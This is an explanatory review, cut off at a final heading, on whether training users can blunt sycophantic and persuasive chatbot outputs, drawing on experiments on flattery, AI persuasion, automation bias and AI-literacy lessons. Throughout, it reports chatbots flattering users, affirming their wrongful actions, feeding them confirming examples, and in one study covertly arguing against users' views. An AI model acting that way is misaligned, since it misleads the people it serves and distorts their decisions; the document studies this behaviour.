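# Can user training counter persuasive and flattering AI outputs?

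## What persuasive and flattering AI does, and what training would have to change

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People now take a lot of advice from them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, who ask about subjects including personal decisions, money, medicine and law.

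Researchers worry that AI advice can talk people into views they did not hold, or assure them that the views they already hold are right. Developers may be able to fix some of this in the models. Another defence is to train users to be sceptical. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran some of the best-known experiments on flattering chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they suggest user training as a complement to changes in the models.

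"Training" can refer to several different interventions. Courses try to raise *AI literacy*, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in judging and using their outputs. *Forewarning* means telling people before a message that its source may try to persuade them. *Inoculation* adds an exercise in which people see a weakened example of the manipulation along with its refutation, to help them resist the real thing later. A *warning label* is a notice in the interface that the user is talking to an AI, or that the AI has a specific fault. *Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes users think or commit to an answer before they can accept the AI's. Some trainers also have people practise with a system designed to make mistakes, to try to weaken *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself.

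### Persuasion, sycophancy and plain error

*AI persuasion* is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices caused by what an AI system says. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user without justification. Both are different from factual error.

Suppose someone is thinking of leaving a job to trade shares full-time. A chatbot that a brokerage has set up to win customers will argue for trading, whatever the user thinks at the outset. A sycophantic chatbot will praise whichever option the user leans towards, calling trading bold or staying in the job sensible. A chatbot that misstates the tax on trading profits is making a factual error, which has no particular relation to what the user believes. One reply can do all three, but the remedies differ. Looking up the tax rate corrects the factual error, but does much less to counter a one-sided selection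 of true statements.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out why. Suppose a user has seen some evidence $d_0$ and spreads belief over possible hypotheses $h$ according to $p(h|d_0)$. The user settles on one guess, $h^*$, tells the chatbot, and receives a new piece of evidence, $d_1$. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws $d_1$ from the way the world really works, and after enough rounds a user who updates by Bayes' rule will favour whichever hypothesis fits the truth best. A sycophantic chatbot draws $d_1$ from $p(d|h^*)$, the world as it would look if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and updates in the ordinary way. Averaging over the guesses users might make and the examples they might receive gives

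$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h|d_0,d_1)\right] = p(h|d_0).$$

The equality holds because the probability of receiving $d_1$ from the sycophantic chatbot, $\sum_{h^*} p(d_1|h^*)\,p(h^*|d_0)$, is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. Averaged across many users, beliefs move no closer to the truth, but each user keeps receiving examples that fit $h^*$ and grows surer of it. This happens because users mistakenly assume that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to their guess, even if they aren't vain or prone to wishful thinking.

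Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the hidden rule, and received further sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess, so fact-checking the sequence would not reveal the mistake. Among people who received random even-number sequences, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give, 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% who succeeded with a chatbot told to confirm every guess.

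Some flattery contains no checkable claim. Cheng and colleagues use the term *social sycophancy* for affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image. In one of their examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you". That reply flatters the user by contradicting their statement, so a lesson about catching false agreement would not cover it.

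### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 queries to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Two thousand of the queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so the human endorsement rate for these posts was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

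The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves on the wrong side of one of these quarrels and read a single reply, either affirming or disapproving. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who got flattering replies judged themselves more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. People also rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the AI again.

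These are large effects for one conversation, but some of the difference may come from the critical replies rather than the flattering ones. Cheng and colleagues compared the two without a neutral reply, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. After three weeks, however, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, and their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI had narrowed.

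Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, and their result contradicted what most people, including experts, expected. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, which included splitting money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

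The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart in their final choices. Talking to the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version left the gap about as wide as it was with no chatbot.

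Slanted advice can pull people towards the middle, probably because it still carries information. A chatbot that mentions five reasons for a choice and three against has still given the user three reasons for doubt. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people who expect a chatbot to flatter them give its praise less weight. Participants who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment showed more of this shift towards the middle than those who used it less, as one would expect if people learn from experience to give praise less weight. This evidence is correlational, and regular users may differ from others in many ways. The finding still matters because training would have to teach users how much weight to give a chatbot's praise.

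The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In both, extra flattery pushed people further towards the position they already held. Cheng and colleagues show that flattering AI leaves people more self-righteous than critical AI does. Conlon and Schwardmann show that, for a wide range of mostly economic decisions, informative advice from a mildly flattering AI is better than no advice, at least where there is a right answer. (On a question of taste or fairness, moving towards other people's choices isn't obviously an improvement.) They add that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity is at stake, and a quarrel with a partner is much closer to that than a savings problem is. They also tested 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026, and found that every one gave more support than opposition, with no significant trend since 2024.

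### How far AI can move an opinion

The closest thing to an upper bound on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was human, and rated their agreement again. AI shifted ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence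 over a control conversation, compared with just under 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then, fell to zero. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also dropped, from about 37 to 12.

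Those 37 claims are a problem for anyone hoping to teach users to check what they read, because they arrive at more than two a minute, too fast for anyone to verify while reading. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The AI's effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later.

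All of these results come from paid conversations about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, that is about 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Another group used the plain chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

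Part of the reason is that 40% of the people who were supposed to get the covert message never did. The message also had little effect on those who received it, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. Timing probably exaggerates the contrast too, since the open conversation came immediately before the survey question. The experiment covered only one issue, and its instruction was deliberately restrained, so a company willing to be less subtle might have a larger effect.

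Users easily recognised the persuasion attempt that worked. After the open conversation, people rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did, yet opinion still moved 21 points. The covert version raised this suspicion by only 0.13 standard deviations. A lesson in spotting persuasion would therefore mostly have told users something they could already see.

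### From the lesson to the decision

If training is to protect anyone from these effects, five things have to happen in order.

1. **Learned.** The user takes in the lesson, for instance that chatbots tend to favour whatever the user already leans towards.
2. **Remembered.** The user still has it weeks later, when a real question comes up.
3. **Applied to this conversation.** The user suspects the reply on the screen, as opposed to chatbots in general.
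4. **Used to discount the output.** The user gives the reply less weight, by something like the right amount.
5. **Carried into a decision.** The user then acts differently: makes the apology, keeps the money, casts the other vote.

Losses compound across the five steps. If each step succeeded for a hypothetical 80% of the people who completed the previous one, training would change the behavior of about a third of trainees ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

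The later links, such as applying a lesson to the conversation at hand, seem to be the weak ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students debug machine-learning code with two chatbots, one far more sycophantic than the other. With the more sycophantic one, students accepted more bad advice and got worse results, but 71% said they noticed no difference between the two. The study was small, but Fortune (2026) reported a similar result from a larger study by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants rated flattering and unflattering replies as about equally objective. Students who don't notice sycophancy could pass any quiz on it and still not realize when to use what they learned.

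Discounting can fail even when people are suspicious. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice worse, but the flattery affected them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford's news service that users are unaware flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic", and warnings about flattery have so far struggled to overcome this problem. The frequent AI users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are a more hopeful case, if they really were discounting.

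A study may measure only one of these links. A quiz right after a course measures learning, and the same quiz two months later measures memory. Asking people whether a reply looked biased tests application, while measuring how much their opinions shift after reading it tests discounting. Only a choice, purchase, donation or submitted answer shows whether the training affected a decision.

The most common measures are people's own ratings of their AI literacy and their trust in AI, and neither is part of the chain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as something a person does and trust as a state of mind. The two are related, but not linearly, since people also rely on a system they half distrust when they are short of time or want to save effort. So if a course lowers trust scores, its students may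 have changed what they do or only what they say about AI.

### Better judgment or blanket distrust

Even a study that measures behaviour can mislead, because people can go wrong with AI advice in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Training might improve *discernment*, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, or it might only shift *response bias*, a general tendency to accept or reject outputs whatever their quality. These two effects can look identical if researchers count only the errors people catch.

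The invented figures below show how. Each group sees 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Trained, discerning | 14 | 72 | 86 |
| Trained, distrustful | 14 | 48 | 62 |

Both trained groups reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 8, so overreliance has fallen equally in both. The discerning group still accepts 72 right answers. The distrustful group now rejects 24 right answers that it would have accepted before training, while catching only 6 more wrong ones.

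A simple measure of discernment is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Untrained users score 90% − 60% = 30 points. The discerning group scores 90% − 30% = 60 points. The distrustful group scores 60% − 30% = 30 points, the same as the untrained users, because its members have learned only to reject answers more often. With this AI, they would have done better without the training, but they might benefit from it if the AI were wrong more often or its errors did more harm.

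If a trial shows people only false or manipulative outputs, researchers can't distinguish those who have learned to recognize such outputs from those who have learned to distrust everything an AI says. The same problem applies to training people to resist persuasion, because persuasion is sometimes in the user's interest. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. People who had learned to resist all AI persuasion would presumably have resisted these conversations too.

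Flattery is harder to score because a question such as whether to apologise to one's sister usually has no agreed correct answer. Researchers have to use a substitute standard, and their choice affects the result. A sycophantic chatbot looks harmful when judged against the opinions of a Reddit community, but a fairly similar one looks modestly helpful when judged against the decisions of people who had no chatbot to ask. A course that taught users to ignore the second chatbot would deprive them of that help.

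## Training people to expect errors from automated aids

Pilots and control-room operators have long relied on automated aids, and psychologists have studied the resulting mistakes since at least the early 1990s. Unlike most questions about flattery, the questions in these experiments have agreed right answers, such as whether a valve is leaking. Researchers can therefore count how often people go along with an aid that is wrong.

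People tend to stop checking a machine that usually works. Researchers call this *complacency*. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives the example of pilots who trust the autopilot so much that they neglect to monitor it. Complacency is hard to separate from automation bias, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably.

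Someone who relies too much on an aid can go wrong in two ways. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, if an aircraft's right engine starts to leak oil and the warning system stays silent, a crew that misses the leak makes an omission error. If the system instead reports a leak in the left engine and the crew shuts that engine down, the crew makes a commission error. Chatbot users can make both errors. They might overlook a clause in a contract because the chatbot's summary left it out, or sign the contract because the chatbot wrongly called the clause harmless.

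### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Some of the most informative training experiments come from a laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could measure how much people checked without relying on their own accounts.

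In the first of these experiments, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave one group only a warning that the aid might fail. Another group practised with an aid that sometimes named the wrong fault. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) point out in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that this group did not check more while the aid was silent. The group had learned that the aid could name the wrong fault, but apparently not that it could miss one.

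Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested an aid that instead missed faults during training. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for ignoring the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day, the experimenters introduced the aid and told all the students that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

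Half of the students then practised on ten faults, all of which the aid caught and diagnosed correctly, so these students had heard about failures but had not seen one. The other half practised on ten faults, two of which the aid missed. To make sure that they noticed the misses, the experimenters had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

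Students who had experienced misses checked the system more often while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people and two, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < .01).

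The difference had largely disappeared by the second miss, when 22.2% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18.2% of the others. The warned students had learned from one real miss roughly what the others had learned in training. Practice with failures therefore seems to work mainly by letting people experience their first failure where it does no damage. This is especially useful in a control room, where the first missed alarm may be a serious one.

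The practice did not protect students from following the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of them followed it, and the proportion was almost equal in the two groups. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, whether or not they had seen the aid miss a fault.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function an aid has. They also see the narrow effect as partly good news, because the students had adjusted their trust in the function that failed without dismissing the whole aid. That looks more like discernment than a general shift towards rejecting its recommendations.

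For chatbots the narrowness is more of a problem. The aid in Berlin had an alarm and a diagnosis, and a trainer could stage a failure of each. A chatbot can invent a fact, leave out an objection or flatter the user, all in the same fluent paragraph. If the Berlin result carries over, people who have practised catching invented facts will not be much better at catching flattery. (This is a long way to extrapolate from 23 engineering students, but no result from these experiments points the other way.)

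### How long one failure is remembered

Reichenbach and colleagues used a newer version of the simulation to follow people for longer after a failure. Their 88 engineering students learned to find faults by hand and had to pass a test on it before taking part. The experimenters then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

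Half of the students started the session with a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the others started with correct ones. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier failure (4.5%).

The length of the run made no significant difference. The two students who made the error despite an earlier failure had both gone through 20 correct diagnoses in between, so the lesson may fade, but two people are too few to tell.

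Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students how much they trusted the aid. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses, but checking stayed high throughout. Over two hours, students who had seen the failure looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who had not, without taking longer. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off. However, these results cover only two hours, and a chatbot user may need the lesson months later.

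Even among students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis, commission errors were far rarer here than in the earlier experiment (20.4% compared with 74%). This may be because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who could diagnose faults well without help, but that is a guess, since the two experiments differ in other ways. If it is right, some of the best protection against a faulty aid comes from ordinary training in the task itself, which a course about AI cannot replace.

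The experiment also shows that people can check an aid and still accept its mistakes. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, but when the experimenters asked afterwards what they had seen, four could not answer correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although it had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it.

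Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In the experiment with missed faults, about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had also opened all the evidence against it. A course can teach people to click on a chatbot's sources, and their click logs will then look good, but clicking does little good if they have already decided the chatbot is right.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

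Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

Manzey also co-authored all the Berlin studies described above, which support the sentence if "prevent" means eliminate. After practice with missed faults, 18.2% of students still overlooked the next one, and two students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after encountering an earlier one. But the studies contradict the sentence if it means that training makes no difference. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single experience of failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters.

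Instructions worked less well than practice. All the students in the missed-faults experiment heard an explicit warning, and four in five of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. But the Berlin researchers had no unwarned group for comparison. Their experiments therefore show that a warning was not enough, but not whether it helped a little.

The claim that "simple practice" cannot overcome complacency needs to distinguish between two kinds of practice, even though a training log would record both as hours of practice. Working for hours with an aid that performs well gives people reason to check it less, while practicing with an aid that visibly fails gives them reason to check it more.

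These experiments support a narrower claim, that people who notice an aid fail during practice become less likely to fall for the same kind of failure over the next few hours, provided they know how to check and have access to the evidence. Some will still fall for it, and the evidence is limited even for this claim because it comes from about 110 engineering students at a single laboratory. However, the effects are large and the researchers measured what people did.

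Parasuraman and Manzey explain that knowing an aid can fail doesn't help more because it doesn't free up attention for watching the aid. They find complacency when people have several tasks and watching the aid competes with the others for attention. Romeo and Conti report that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it gets worse as the aid's output becomes harder to verify. They find that explanations of an AI's reasoning are often not enough to make people's decisions more accurate, but that people who put more effort into verification become less complacent.

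### Doctors with AI training

Doctors who consult a chatbot can't verify its answer as easily as the Berlin students could, because no gauge shows whether a diagnosis is right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

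Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

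Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when the advice was error-free and 76.1% when some of it was wrong.

The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that bias remained after 20 hours of training but not whether the training reduced it. Doctors without the course might have lost the same 14 points or more.

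Part of the 14-point gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Even a doctor who never looked at ChatGPT would tend to score lower than one who copied correct answers from it. A third group working without any AI would have let the researchers separate the two effects. However, the researchers altered only three of the six cases. If the whole loss fell on those three, it averaged about 28 points on each.

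In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) supplemented training with information about the AI's accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 physicians, all trained to use AI, who worked on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group saw only the suggestions. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each suggestion, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

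All 72 doctors had received training, so the gain was in addition to any effect of the training. They saw both cues together, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The light beside each case is more likely to have helped, because it gave doctors guidance on individual cases. A general course can teach them that one suggestion in ten is wrong, but they still have to work out which one.

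Medical students seem to have the same difficulty. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

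This study also had no untrained group, so it provides little evidence about the lecture's effect. Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, seven in ten became more accurate after listening to the advice, so teaching students to resist it could make some of them less accurate.

### When a reminder was enough

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people who received a warning with people who did not. In its three experiments, participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI's recommendation appeared above the tissue. The AI was biased in that it gave ten wrong recommendations, all for pictures with the same close mix of colours. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI, so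 that the researchers could see whether they had picked up its bias.

The warnings were short. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read neither statement. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third also added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table gives the error rate on the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

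| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

(The rates for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.)

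In the first two experiments, a warning of a sentence or two cut people's errors by roughly half, although in the first experiment the difference was statistically significant only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers quote an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, since people who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from people who read "80% correct".

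The third experiment repeated the second with one added group and a notice saying whether the AI was on or off. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with AI help made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people without it. After the AI went off, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned one (15% against 24%), but not significantly fewer. Vicente and Matute still infer that the warning gave some protection, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI help, while the warned group did not. This argument is indirect, and a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would have been much more convincing.

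The reminder worked partly because the task was easy. In earlier experiments with similar pictures, people working alone got at most 6% wrong. A participant who doubted the AI only had to look at the tissue shown next to the recommendation. The warning also came just before the task, which took less than 15 minutes, and participants didn't have to monitor a life-support system at the same time.

People seem to have noticed the AI's mistakes without the reminder, so it may have worked by making them more willing to trust their own judgment. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about accuracy guessed afterwards that 22.3% of the recommendations were wrong. The true figure was 16.7%, and their guess was closer than that of either group that had read a figure. Yet they followed the wrong recommendations most often.

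Participants' reports of noticing errors fit this only loosely. In the second experiment, where the warning worked, 93% of warned participants said they had noticed mistakes by the AI, compared with 81.6% of the others. In the third, where the warning mostly failed, the figures were about 85% and 81%.

The first experiment does not show whether the warned participants became more discerning or simply distrusted all of the AI's recommendations. They rejected more of the wrong recommendations and did no worse on pictures where the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI completely would have produced the same pattern, because its correct recommendations added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves. To tell discernment from blanket distrust, researchers would need a task that people do badly alone and on which the AI often helps, such as medical diagnosis or many of the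 questions people ask chatbots.

Warnings have failed on other tasks. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 experiment by Vered and colleagues, who explained an AI's limitations to participants and told them they could overrule it. Participants still followed its wrong advice. Those whose first impression of the AI was bad were more reluctant to follow it. This is closer to the Berlin finding that people learn from seeing an aid fail.

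Both kinds of lesson work only if the user can find out that the aid was wrong. In Berlin, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, and in the Deusto experiments, the answer was visible in the picture. Participants in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had neither kind of evidence, and a reminder that chatbots make mistakes would have sent them looking for an error that wasn't there. People who ask a chatbot to judge a quarrel may likewise never learn that its verdict was wrong, so they get little of the experience that made the Berlin students more careful.

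## Teaching people how language models work

The Berlin students became careful because they had seen an aid fail. Trainers can't stage every way a chatbot can fail, so most AI-literacy courses instead try to explain how chatbots work and let people infer how they might fail.

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word (strictly a *token*, which may be only part of a word) and adding it to the text. If a user asks for an article on the history of a small village, the model can produce a title, author and year that look right even if no such article exists, because it has learned what references look like. A user who understands this should check the reference, but needn't check that Paris is the capital of France. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes the aim of such teaching as recalibrating trust instead of increasing it. If teaching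 works this way, it should make people better at telling reliable outputs from unreliable ones, not just warier.

*Conceptual* lessons cover how a model works and why it makes mistakes. *Procedural* lessons cover what to do with an answer, such as rephrasing the question or looking up the source. People can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Verí (2026) notes in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of how researchers measure competence with AI, that someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly, while someone else may know little about the technology but verify its output carefully.

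Knowing how language models work may help a user guess which kinds of questions are risky, but it doesn't let them see whether a particular answer is wrong. A procedure for checking answers can help with that, but it takes effort, and people often turn to a chatbot to save effort.

### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of high school, randomly assigned to two groups. The 17 in the control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The 19 in the lesson group read the same introduction, followed by an explanation of next-word prediction, advice on writing prompts, and screenshots of ChatGPT making mistakes. The lesson ended with tips to ask a question several times, request the reasoning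 and verify facts. On average, the lesson group read for 4.3 minutes and the control group for 0.9.

Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles from a competition category for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and pupils said whether they would use it. Four of the answers were right, and the other four looked plausible but contained errors that a careful reader could find. One of the wrong answers put an object's weight at minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still adopted it.

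Across all four wrong answers, pupils adopted ChatGPT's suggestion 52.1% of the time.

| | Lesson group (19) | Control group (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right suggestions ignored | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The seven-point difference in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the increase in underreliance was (p = .025). However, the paper's title is too strong, because the trial had too few pupils to rule out a large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise.

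The effect it found looks more like distrust than better judgment. Pupils in the control group accepted correct suggestions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points in the lesson group. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that should have reduced overreliance too. But the lesson group adopted fewer suggestions of both kinds, and 36 pupils are too few to tell whether the two drops differed in size.

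The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. When pupils declined ChatGPT's answer, they had to choose from four others, because the researchers had removed it from the list to stop them from picking it anyway. A pupil who preferred to work alone and reached the same correct answer as ChatGPT would have been unable to choose it, and would have been counted as ignoring good advice. The lesson ended by reminding pupils that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking", which may have encouraged some of them to work alone.

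When pupils rejected a wrong suggestion, they did only slightly better than guessing. They then chose the right answer in 22 of 69 cases (32%), while guessing would have given 25%. The Berlin experiments suggested that skill in the task protects people from a faulty aid, and most of these pupils seem to have lacked that skill. They also couldn't use the tips on asking again, because they had only a screenshot.

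Another short text worked better in a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, cited by Puppart and Aru. Five minutes of reading reduced both overreliance and underreliance on AI. However, the earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite used simulated AI systems instead of a language model.

### A two-hour workshop

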